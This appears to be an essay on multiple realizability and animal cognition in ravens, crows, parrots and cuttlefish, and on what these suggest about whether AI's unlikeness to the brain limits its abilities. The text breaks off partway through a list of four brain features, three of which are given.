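Hilary Putnam argued against this identity theory in a 1967 paper, "Psychological Predicates", later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, he argued, that state must be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs, since octopuses are molluscs and Putnam was sure they feel pain. It must also be impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain, and occur in any extraterrestrial that can. The theory covers every mental state, so one that has different physical bases in different species would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such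 a state exists, and suggested hunger, which both octopuses and mammals have.

Putnam thought pain probably has different physical bases in different species, but this was an empirical claim that could be wrong. He acknowledged that octopus and mammal eyes have almost the same structure, although they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. Evolution might also always produce the same physical basis for pain, but he considered that an ambitious hypothesis.

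He proposed instead that a mental state is a functional state, defined by what causes it, what other states it leads to and what the organism then does. He modelled an organism as a table that gives, for each combination of current state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each action. For example, the table might give a thirsty animal that sees water a very high probability of drinking and then no longer being thirsty. The table does not include neurons, so anything that follows the same table has the same functional organisation, whatever it is made of.

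Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, gave three kinds of evidence for Putnam's bet:

- Brains can reassign work. Early damage can lead right-handed people to develop language in the right hemisphere instead of the left.
- Distantly related species often evolve similar behaviour because they face similar problems. Their psychology may be similar for the same reason, even if their physiology is not.
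- For any organism, it is probably possible to build a machine with a similar psychology and a very different physical make-up.

Block and Fodor say that the point about machines holds only if psychological terms could apply to a machine at all. A critic who doubts this will not accept the point as evidence, so it cannot settle the dispute about AI.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science except basic physics. His example was Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that covered all payments would be a long list of things with nothing physical in common, and it would leave out what makes them payments. Fodor thought psychology probably relates to the brain in the same way. Every mental event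 may be a physical event without each type of mental event matching one type of physical event. He added that if machines could share an organism's psychology, the old idea of reducing every science to physics was "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation".

According to Polger, the mainstream view in the philosophy of mind is still that mental states do not reduce to brain states. But critics of the octopus argument have raised points that matter for AI.

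### Comparing minds loosely and brains closely

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that the octopus argument describes mental states in less detail than brains. A person and an octopus share hunger only if we describe it loosely, as something that makes an animal look for food, because they look for different foods in different ways. Philosophers who describe hunger loosely and brains in detail will find one mental state with many brain states. If we describe both loosely, the brains match too, and if we describe both in detail, the mental states also differ.

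They argue that neuroscientists already compare brains loosely enough to find matches. Korbinian Brodmann, whose map of 47 areas in the human brain is still in use, studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought equivalent. Researchers worked out much of the human visual system from experiments on monkeys. Brain-imaging studies average the results of many people, which would blur the findings if each person's brain did the task differently.

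Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, disputes that brain mapping counts against multiple realizability. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on the philosophy blog Brains, raises the question of what a loose description of a brain mechanism would be. Vision can be narrowed to colour vision, and then to vision with three types of colour receptor, but there is no obvious series like that for cells. Bechtel and Mundale limit their conclusion to living things, and most of their evidence comes from mammals, which inherited their brains from a common ancestor.

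If they are right, their point also weakens the argument that AI is limited because it is unlike the brain. A brain and an artificial network may well have the same mechanism when described loosely, in which case the premise that they differ is false. A detailed description shows different mechanisms, but it also shows different abilities, down to the particular mistakes each makes. A critic would still have to show that these detailed differences limit how broad or deep an AI's abilities can be.

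### Jade and pain

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) accepts for the sake of argument that mental states have many physical bases, and asks whether they are then suitable for scientific study. He compares pain with jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find that all of them are green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so the statement "jade is green" is much less secure than it looked.

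By the same reasoning, if sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans because of how our brains are wired, we shouldn't expect them to do so in Martians whose pain depends on a very different mechanism. Kim concludes that there may be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain, but no single science of pain.

One might object that any category can be split this way. We can divide emeralds into African and non-African, yet we still generalise from one group to the other. Kim replies that African and non-African emeralds are similar in the respects that matter, while jadeite and nephrite are not. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that having many physical bases disqualifies a psychological category from science.

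Kim's argument helps explain why passing the bar exam tells us less about a language model than about a person. A machine with one of our abilities need not have the others, just as we can infer little about nephrite from the colour of jadeite.

Some generalisations carry over, however, because they follow from the task. For example, anything that adds correctly will get the same total whatever the order of the numbers. Generalisations that depend on the mechanism, such as which sums take longest or cause the most errors, may not carry over. Kim's argument is therefore a reason to test machines separately, but not a reason to expect a limit on what they can do.

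### Which differences count?

A blue corkscrew and a red one are not two different mechanisms for opening wine. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who has worked on the subject with Polger, complains that many supposed cases of multiple realizability are no better than this. As a review of *The Multiple Realization Book* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, Polger and Shapiro set four conditions. They are easiest to follow with corkscrews:

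- The two things belong to the same kind by one classification, for example because both remove corks.
- They belong to different kinds by another classification. One uses a single lever and the other uses a pair of arms with gears.
- The features that separate them must be among those that make them the same kind of thing. Levers and gears help to pull the cork, and colour does not.
- The difference must be more than ordinary variation within the kind. If a small difference in the mechanism merely makes one corkscrew slightly faster than another, it does not count.

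By this test, following a different procedure can be a relevant difference, but running on chips instead of neurons is not one in itself. The Clock and Pizza networks probably pass, since both do modular addition but use different steps to get the answer.

Rosenberg (2001) replies to a dilemma posed by Shapiro. If several mechanisms all work because of some feature they share, then the ability comes down to that feature. If they share no such feature, there may be no scientific laws about the ability. Rosenberg says that Shapiro has overlooked the main way multiple realization arises in nature. Still, if every way of being generally intelligent relies on the same feature, a machine will need it too, however different it is otherwise.

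Polger describes an experiment that is weaker evidence for flexible brains than it first appears. Researchers rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The ferrets could see, but much worse than normal ferrets. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex, and processing visual signals seems to have caused this change. So the rewired ferrets did not have quite the same ability as normal ferrets, and their mechanism was not entirely different.

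The blog post *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies* (Man Without Qualities, 2007) discusses an earlier book in which Shapiro argues more broadly that only a few kinds of brain could produce abilities like ours. Those abilities would then be less like a kite, which can be paper or nylon, than like a corkscrew, which has to be rigid to work. Part of the evidence is that mammals' brains tend to arrange sensory information as maps, so that, for example, neighbouring points in the visual scene activate neighbouring cells.

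If Shapiro is right, being unlike the brain is some evidence of a limit, because a design picked at random would probably be the wrong kind. But engineers choose AI designs for their performance, not at random, and train them on the tasks. Training can produce brain-like features that no one put in, as it did in the networks that learned to recognise objects. The mammals in Shapiro's example also share an ancestor, so their common features may partly reflect inheritance. Shapiro's claim also allows for more than one workable design, and we can't tell from it which designs those are.

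In *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro also say that a lack of evidence that a mental state actually has several physical bases should make it harder, not easier, to show that it could have them. They give little weight to arguments from fictional robots such as Commander Data of *Star Trek*. This standard seems fair. Trained networks that add or recognise objects are real, so they meet it for those abilities, but not for general intelligence.

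### Different materials, but not just any design

Most of this debate is about mental states such as pain and hunger, and saying that a machine has an ability is a weaker claim than saying it has a mental state. We judge whether something can add by its results, so a machine that reliably gives the right totals can add, whether or not it is in the same mental state as a person doing sums. Someone could reject Putnam's account of pain and still accept that many different mechanisms can add.

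Multiple realizability therefore removes one reason to expect a ceiling on AI, which is that AI isn't made like us. It doesn't show that any particular AI system can become generally intelligent, because architecture still matters even if the substrate can vary. For example, a laptop can sort a list as well as a person can, but only if it follows a procedure that sorts.

The functionalist Hilary Putnam thought that a creature capable of pain would need something like a set of preferences, a way of learning from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, the psychologists Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz defend the "cognition thesis" that many structurally different systems can have cognition if their parts are arranged appropriately. They leave cognitive science to find out which arrangements are appropriate.

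Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, accepts multiple realizability but is very critical of current AI. Seol points out that the brain's areas differ in structure according to what they do. The primary visual area has a dense fourth layer of cells, while an area that detects motion has thick fifth and sixth layers. But AI developers use much the same Transformer for text, images and sound. Seol compares the Transformer to the hippocampus, which links things together and remembers sequences of events, and proposes building AI from several structurally different modules.

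Seol's best evidence from AI is that convolutional networks, which look at small patches of an image at a time, learned to recognise images from a fraction of the data that later designs needed. This shows that a suitable structure can save data, but a less suitable one may still catch up with more training. When Gokce and colleagues trained Transformers enough, the Transformers matched recordings from the visual system as closely as a network modelled on that system did. Seol also grants that structure limits what a piece of brain can compute without fully determining it.

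### When a failed test misleads

The linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance applies to failures as well as successes. Millière and Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that AI researchers usually apply it only to successes. When a language model does well, researchers look for a trick, but when it does badly, they conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call that conclusion auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks other causes of failure.

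Sometimes a test demands a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. In another study, people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

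A model may also fail because it does too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can process a problem repeatedly before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more rounds it correctly favoured "glow sticks". In other cases one process inside a network interferes with another, as when memorised answers hid a general method for modular addition.

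Psychologists who study animals have met the same problem. Voudouris and colleagues describe a test of whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container out of the dog's sight, leaves the reward somewhere else and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly at finding the reward, apparently because they followed the container, but other tests suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects. Similarly, language models have had trouble with sums such as 100,100,100 + 999,999 because of how they split long numbers into tokens. Splitting the digits from right to left greatly improved their results.

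It would be easy to excuse every failure by blaming a separate obstacle. The explanation is convincing when someone removes the obstacle and the system then succeeds, as happened with Lampinen's examples and the long sums. It is weaker in a dispute about analogies between strings of letters, where models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Webb and colleagues blamed the need to count positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf say only that this could explain the gap. If it does, the models may still be able to reason by analogy, but they will fail at the whole task until someone supplies a tool or improves their counting.

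### A lookup table and an algorithm

Mechanistic chauvinism leads people to conclude that a model's solution is not general because its method differs from the human one, even when the model performs as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking instead whether the model's strategy is robust and general.

Addition illustrates the difference. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and is always right within that range, but it cannot add 100 and 1. Covering all numbers of up to ten digits would take 10<sup>20</sup> entries. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A model that relied on a giant table would therefore not be competent at addition, while one with an unfamiliar but general method would be. The table would be inadequate even if people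 used one, because it cannot handle new cases.

Millière and Rathkopf think research has to start from human abilities, but they use these as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. Critics might reply that human thinking is the right standard because humans are the only undisputed example of the kind of thinking in question. But if we define an ability partly by its biological machinery, computers are ruled out by definition, and experiments can't help settle the question.

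A related rule is that a machine's behaviour is no evidence of a general ability unless we have a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as a link between the machine's words and the world. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, shows that this rule has the absurd consequence that passing a test for the ability can be evidence against a system having the feature the ability requires. In a made-up example, 40% of systems have the required feature, only these can have the ability, and half of them do. A random system then has a 20% chance of having the ability, and under the rule, passing a test must leave this at 20%. But the rule lets a pass count for systems known to have the feature, so suppose that it raises their chance from 50% to 80%. These figures are consistent only if passing lowers the chance that a system has the feature from 40% to 25%,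 since 80% of 25% is 20%. Failing would then be evidence that the system has the feature.

An unfamiliar method can still be a bad one. One network identified a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence, but after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice, it labeled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on superficial features and that their recognition is brittle. The philosopher Cameron Buckner is more sympathetic to the networks in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. He notes that some of these features do predict correctly what is in natural images, and that people may miss them only because their eyesight is not sharp enough. Both discussions cite the same study of these features, and both can be right, because a feature may work well on ordinary photographs and fail when someone deliberately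 tampers with the picture. A network's competence therefore depends on the range of conditions it faces.

### Comparing machines with real people

Buckner's larger worry is that critics compare machines with an idealised human, a bias called anthropofabulation. It combines two errors. One is to define an ability by how humans do it, such as assuming that only animals that navigate by sight can have mental maps, when a bat might build one from echoes. The other is to imagine that people are more rational and self-aware than they are.

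Differences in testing conditions can distort comparisons between children and apes. Researchers have tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. They have also tested children with members of their own species and chimpanzees with members of another. Anyone who thinks human ability doesn't depend on such support will tend to treat these differences as trivial.

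Buckner sees the same mistake in the complaint that neural networks need far more data than people do. He estimates that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets tens of thousands of examples, though it may seem like one. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so ten minutes provides 6,000 to 7,200 views, many from different angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and recordings from rats suggest that it can even rehearse maze routes the animal has never taken.

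The correction narrows the gap in efficiency but does not always close it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played more than 100 million games against itself. Buckner says Lee could not have played more than 50,000, so he would have had to replay each game about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

Buckner makes a similar point about the complaint that nobody can explain a network's decisions. People are often wrong about the causes of their own decisions, so opacity counts against machines only if people, or some other alternative, do better. Comparing machines with real people instead of an ideal is fairer, but it can still be demanding. A machine does worse than real people if it fails at something most of them can do with the same amount of help.

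## Have animals with very different brains reached similar abilities?

For the first half of the twentieth century, neuroanatomists inferred from the differences between bird and human brains that birds act mostly by reflex and do little learning or deciding, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*. Birds have no neocortex, the sheet of six ordered layers of neurons that covers most of the human brain and that researchers associate with reasoning, planning and language. Instead, they have what look like shapeless clusters of cells. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brains at Ruhr University Bochum, told the magazine that this view implied a bird could never learn what a mammal learns easily.

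The view lasted for decades. When the psychologist Irene Pepperberg began working with grey parrots in the late 1970s, reviewers sometimes made comments such as "What are you smoking?" (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024, *Why birds are smart*). Her parrot Alex learned to count objects and name their colours.

The old argument assumed that learning and planning need a neocortex, but nobody had shown this. The modern argument about AI makes the same kind of unproven assumption. Researchers knew that mammals have a neocortex and birds do not, but most of the demanding tests of what birds can do came later.

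### Ravens, crows and apes

One of the broadest comparisons is *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020). The team included Esther Herrmann, who had earlier worked with other researchers to design a set of tests for chimpanzees, orangutans and small children. They adapted these tests for ravens, which point and pull with their beaks. They hand-raised eight ravens and tested them at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. One bird lost interest in the second round and dropped out.

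The ravens faced fifteen tasks, nine about the physical world and six about the social one. In one task, a raven saw two pieces of cloth, one with food on it and one with food beside it, and had to pull the cloth that would bring the food closer. In another, a person tried and failed to take the lid off one of two cups, and the raven had to choose that cup.

The ravens did as well at four months as at sixteen. They matched the apes at judging quantities and reading a person's intentions, and scored slightly below them on cause and effect and on communication. They were clearly worse at spatial tasks, such as keeping track of food when someone moved the cups around. The evidence that the gap depended on the type of task was borderline (p = 0.059), meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 6% of the time.

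The poor spatial scores are odd, because wild ravens hide food in many places and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that their birds may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. They also warn that results from eight ravens cannot be generalized to the species, let alone to all corvids, the family that includes crows, jays and magpies.

Memory experiments test fewer birds on many more trials. Working memory holds information for a few moments while an animal uses it, and in people its size goes along with performance on intelligence tests. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (Balakhonov and Rose, 2017) reports a ten-day test of two carrion crows that had trained for about ten months. A crow saw two to five coloured squares, which vanished briefly and came back with one colour changed. It had to peck the changed square.

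The crows were right about 95% of the time with two squares, 82% with three, about 76% with four and about 57% with five. A crow guessing among five squares would be right 20% of the time. Balakhonov and Rose estimate that the birds could hold about four items in memory. That is also the usual estimate for healthy people and the figure for two monkeys that did almost the same task in another laboratory. The crows did better than the monkeys with few squares but got worse more sharply with five, so the limit may not work the same way in both.

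Such numbers depend heavily on the method. Other studies have put the capacity of rhesus monkeys at two items and that of pigeons at one or two. Balakhonov and Rose therefore copied the monkeys' task closely, although the monkeys answered with an eye movement, while the crows could look around before they pecked.

Tests of self-control also suggest that animals with very different brains can reach similar abilities. In a common test, an animal learns to take food from the end of an opaque tube. It is then given a transparent tube and has to go round to the open end instead of lunging at the food it can see. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues reported that, across 36 species, animals with larger brains tended to do better on tests of this kind. Two years later, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens succeeded on every trial with the tube and that jackdaws and New Caledonian crows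 came close, so all three did as well as great apes.

### Are the birds really planning?

Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath also tested planning in a 2017 experiment with five ravens. The birds learned to open a box with a particular tool and to swap a token for food. Later they had to choose between a small piece of food they could eat right away and the tool or token, which was useless at that moment. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the ravens passed up the food, took the tool or token, and used it the next day to get a bigger reward.

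The ravens may have chosen the tool without planning, simply because they had learned to value it when it led to good food during training. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simple computer model of learning by association could reproduce their choices. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, lists raven planning among several feats whose explanation is still disputed, including dropping stones into water to raise its level and pulling up food on a string.

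This dispute is about how the birds choose a tool, and it matters for what they can do only where the two explanations predict different behaviour. Both predict that a trained raven will take the tool. If a bird only values familiar tools, it should fail when it needs an object that has never brought it food, while a bird that plans might succeed. Some abilities in birds are harder to explain by association. According to the same review, chicks with no relevant experience can get round a barrier by first moving away from what they want.

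Güntürkün and colleagues cite two reviews, one covering eight kinds of ability and the other 28, which found that corvids and parrots perform much like non-human primates across the range. This breadth suggests that the birds' skills are not just narrow adaptations, like a spider's web-building. Some of their behaviour in the wild is also hard to explain as a fixed instinct. Cockatoos in Sydney learned from one another to open household bins, the habit spread to 44 suburbs, and people had to invent ways to keep the lids shut.

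Performing like an ape is a modest standard, however. Children aged two and a half also took the ape tests, and they did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and much better on the social ones. No bird has learned mathematics or held an open-ended conversation.

### Do birds think in the same steps?

Different species can reach similar scores in different ways, but their errors give some clues about how they do it. Pigeons, monkeys and people all find it easier to tell two numbers apart when the gap between them is large. Young corvids learn about hidden objects in the same stages as human infants, and make the same mistakes before they reach each stage. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals use very similar mental processes, but Pika and colleagues caution that similar behaviour need not mean similar processes.

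If Güntürkün and colleagues are right, the birds' brains differ from ours mainly in their physical parts (Marr's implementation level) and use much the same procedure. Birds would then be good evidence that intelligence doesn't need a particular layout of cells, but weaker evidence that it can come from a very different procedure, which is the kind of difference critics of AI often have in mind.

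Long-term memory may be an exception. Mammals strengthen new memories during sleep, when the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, interacts with the cortex in characteristic rhythms. Birds lack several of those rhythms and the connection between the hippocampus and the area that corresponds to the prefrontal cortex. Scans of sleeping pigeons showed no activity in the hippocampus. Yet birds that store food have the best recorded memories of any non-human animals, and they need their hippocampus to find what they hid. Güntürkün and colleagues think that birds may store and retrieve memories differently, though nobody knows how this would work.

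### Small brains, many neurons

Corvids and parrots have brains that weigh 1 to 25 grams. Even an ostrich, which is heavier than most people, has a brain of about 40 grams. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams. Among mammals, researchers have mostly reported complex abilities in species with brains of 400 to 1,600 grams, such as dolphins, seals and apes.

Bird brains make up part of the difference by packing neurons more densely. Güntürkün and colleagues report that bird brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same volume, and up to four times as many as rodent brains. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals. The share is 78% in songbirds and 62% in parrots, compared with 19% in primates. A rook's brain weighs the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many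 neurons in its pallium.

A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium and a kea (a New Zealand parrot) about 1.28 billion, still far fewer than a chimpanzee's 7.4 billion or so. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Ravens are not far behind chimpanzees on the test battery, as they would be if the number of pallial neurons alone determined performance.

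Güntürkün and colleagues suggest counting only the associative neurons, which lie between the areas that handle the senses and those that control movement. Crows have twice as many of these as ostriches, although their brains are 2.5 times smaller. They also have about as many as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex, but Güntürkün and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors crows, because chimpanzees have associative neurons elsewhere too.

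In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) doubt that any such count measures intelligence. They compare using one to judging an engine's design by its number of cylinders. The number may correlate with acceleration, but it explains little about how the engine works, and even less when comparing a car with an aeroplane.

Bird brains are also more ordered than early anatomists saw. Over the past few years, researchers have traced layers and columns of cells throughout the sensory areas that make up more than half of the bird pallium. Güntürkün and colleagues think a layered sheet may be especially good for mapping what an animal sees, hears and touches.

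The clusters, though, do what the old view held only the neocortex could do. One cluster at the back of the bird pallium, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), does for birds roughly what the prefrontal cortex does for us. Its neurons respond to abstract rules and to numbers, including zero, and damage to it impairs working memory. This is the best evidence that the early anatomists were wrong to infer, from its lack of layers, that this part of the brain could not plan or remember.

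### One origin or two?

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. If that ancestor already had the circuits that support intelligence, both groups inherited the same basic design, and the abilities of birds would be weak evidence that a very different design can work. If the circuits evolved separately, there are at least two routes to similar abilities.

Anatomists have argued since the 1960s about whether birds and mammals inherited similar brain circuits or evolved them separately. According to Quanta Magazine, Harvey Karten, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds. In a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, he found circuits that resembled those of the mammalian neocortex, and he concluded in 1969 that both groups had inherited them. Decades later, Luis Puelles of the University of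 Murcia compared embryos, found that the two regions grow from different parts of the early pallium, and concluded that they evolved independently.

In February 2025 the journal Science published three studies that bear on the dispute. The first, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025), compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three are amniotes, the group that contains mammals, birds and reptiles. In each species, information from the senses passes through a chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The second combines these signals, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

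To find out when each kind of neuron forms, the researchers injected chick embryos on day 4, 6 or 8 of development with a chemical that cells build into their DNA when they divide. Neurons that formed around the time of the injection kept a permanent mark, and the researchers later looked at where those neurons had ended up. The order in which the different kinds form in mice was already well known.

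In the mouse neocortex, the neurons that send signals out form first, then the receivers, then the combiners. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the receivers form first. In a second region of the chick brain, the hyperpallium, neurons with all three roles form over the same days, so when a neuron forms does not predict its job. Geckos seem to have an order like the chick's in one region and an order like the mouse's in another, but this result comes from only eight embryos, too few for the researchers to run statistical tests.

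They then used single-cell RNA sequencing, which shows which genes each cell is using, on 3,123 early-forming neurons from chicks and 3,634 from mice, but did not sequence gecko cells. A computer grouped the neurons by similar gene activity, regardless of species. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, consisted almost entirely of cells from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, did.

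The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024 preprint, later published in *Science*), compared 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus also matched, but most of those elsewhere in the pallium did not. One exception was the mesopallium, a bird region whose neurons resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Zaremba told *Quanta Magazine* that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types."

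The results suggest that the circuits evolved separately. If birds and mammals had inherited their circuit from a common ancestor, we would expect their embryos to build it in the same place, in the same order and from the same kinds of cell. The hyperpallium does grow from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex, but its neurons form in a different order. The dorsal ventricular ridge differs from the neocortex in both place and order, and most of the excitatory cells do not match either. By contrast, in an earlier study with the same marking method, members of the team found that neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, form in much the same order in several amniote species, as we would expect if it was inherited.

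The inference assumes that inherited structures still develop the way they did in the common ancestor, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge relying on this. Other researchers count two cells as the same type if they use the same genes, wherever in the embryo they formed. Researchers also disagree about whether the evidence supports Puelles or Karten. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's view. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the first study and co-led the second, said both were right.

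### What birds and mammals inherited

The bird and mammal lineages started with some biology in common. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, looked at enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when and where a cell uses a gene. It used deep learning to find the patterns in enhancers that are typical of each type of cell. These patterns were very similar in birds and mammals for inhibitory neurons and for cells that are not neurons. Mice, chickens and humans also share some enhancers that influence how the neocortex or the dorsal ventricular ridge develops.

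In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the first study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop very differently in the embryo. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but their wings are both modified forelimbs inherited from the same flightless ancestor. Similarly, birds and mammals seem to have evolved their circuits separately using some shared parts, including inhibitory neurons and the genetic switches that control them.

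Birds are therefore a second case of complex thinking in a brain without a neocortex, but only a partly independent one. A lineage that split off much earlier would be a better test.

### Octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are cephalopods, a group of molluscs. Their line split from ours more than 500 million years ago, long before any animal had a pallium. Any brain our common ancestor had was probably small and simple, so cephalopods evolved their large nervous systems independently. The octopus, Putnam's example, does have a brain very different from ours.

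An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can taste what they touch. Barton and Barrett point out that the parts of its central brain that control movement have no map of the body like the one in a mammal's brain. A severed arm keeps making complex exploratory movements for a while, so some of the control must be in the arm itself.

Octopuses have escaped from aquarium tanks, solved puzzles, unscrewed jar lids and carried shells to use as shields. Most of these reports began as observations of a few animals, and they don't show how well an octopus would do on a wide range of tasks. Experiments with cuttlefish are better controlled.

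In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported a test of whether cuttlefish can remember what they ate, where and how long ago. Twenty-four cuttlefish learned that a piece of prawn came back at one place in the tank after a short wait, while live shrimp, which they liked better, came back at another place only after three hours. The places changed every day, so the animals had to remember that day's meal and how much time had passed. They learned to do this, and those near the end of their two-year lives did as well as young ones. Psychologists call this ability episodic-like memory, because nobody knows whether the animal relives the event as a person might.

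The same year, Schnell and colleagues tested whether cuttlefish would wait for better food. Six animals could take a piece of prawn at once or wait for a live shrimp behind a transparent door. If they took the prawn, the researchers removed the shrimp. When the shrimp's door was going to open, the cuttlefish waited, the most patient for more than two minutes. When a symbol on the door showed it would stay shut, they took the prawn. The ones that waited longest also learned fastest in a separate test, a link researchers had earlier found in chimpanzees and people.

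Cuttlefish show self-control without the complicated societies and tool use that are a common explanation for it in apes and crows. Schnell and colleagues suggest that a cuttlefish benefits from waiting for a good meal because it spends most of its time camouflaged and exposes itself to predators whenever it feeds. If so, similar behaviour evolved for different reasons, in a brain with none of the structures that support it in mammals or birds.

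The evidence from cephalopods is narrower than the evidence from birds. It comes from small numbers of captive animals and covers memory, patience and a good deal of problem solving, but it is little help in judging how general their abilities are.

### Bodies and unfair tests

Barton and Barrett object to the way researchers usually interpret these results. Many comparative psychologists assume that thinking is a kind of computation separate from the senses and muscles, so that a crow, an ape and an octopus can have the same ability in different bodies. Barton and Barrett call this an evolutionary form of functionalism, the view Putnam defended. They argue that thinking cannot be separated from the way an animal senses and moves, and that terms like "planning" and "general intelligence" come from human psychology and may not correspond to anything real in other species.

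In the A-not-B test, an adult hides a toy several times in one place, then in a second place while a human baby watches. Babies below a certain age still reach for the first place. Psychologists long took this as a sign that the baby had no stable idea of the hidden toy. But a baby who fails can pass if someone puts weights on its arms or moves it from sitting to standing. Neither change gives the baby a new idea about objects, so passing must depend partly on how the baby controls its body.

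Animal tests have the same weakness. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues found in 2016 that New Caledonian crows did better on a version of the A-not-B test after they had practised following a human hand. When other researchers gave four species of parrot the test battery on which ravens had matched apes, the parrots scored at chance on most of it. Parrots do well in many other experiments, so their low scores probably reflect the test more than their ability. Pika and colleagues note that the ravens' testers were two people the birds had known since infancy, while the parrots' testers were ten familiar people who had not raised them and four strangers.

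In these cases performance probably understates competence, and in others, as with Clever Hans, it may overstate it.

If thinking is inseparable from a body, as Barton and Barrett argue, a program without one might never think as we do. They accept that very different animals can behave in similar ways and solve similar problems, but they expect the brains and processes behind the behaviour to differ, and they reject inferring a similar kind of mind from similar behaviour. Their view is still compatible with many mechanisms giving systems the same abilities.

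Their criticism does weaken one use of the animal evidence. If there is no single general intelligence to compare across species, we can't infer much from a raven matching a chimpanzee on fifteen tasks about how the two would compare on others.

### Four features that may be hard to replace

In *Birds have developed complex brains independently of mammals*, a news release from the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque, García-Moreno says the studies in Science show that evolution has found "multiple solutions to building complex brains". Tosches emphasizes the constraints, telling Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" in making an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates. The circuits in birds and mammals have different origins and mostly different excitatory cells, but they ended up remarkably alike. García-Moreno himself compares them to the pyramids that people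 built separately in Egypt and South America, because a pyramid is a stable shape.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found some support for this in a computer model. When they simulated the growth of the mouse and chick circuits in the order that real embryos follow, the two networks developed similar spontaneous activity. They suggest that similar demands shaped both circuits.

Güntürkün and colleagues go further and list four features that clever birds and clever mammals share. They think that the features evolved separately in each group, and that they may therefore be hard to replace:

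- A large number of associative neurons in the pallium, between the areas for the senses and those for movement.
- An area that works like the prefrontal cortex, which is the NCL in birds. It connects to all the other associative areas and takes part in almost every kind of thinking.
- A dense supply of nerve fibres that release dopamine into the associative areas. The dopamine signals that an action has succeeded and helps the brain select relevant information.
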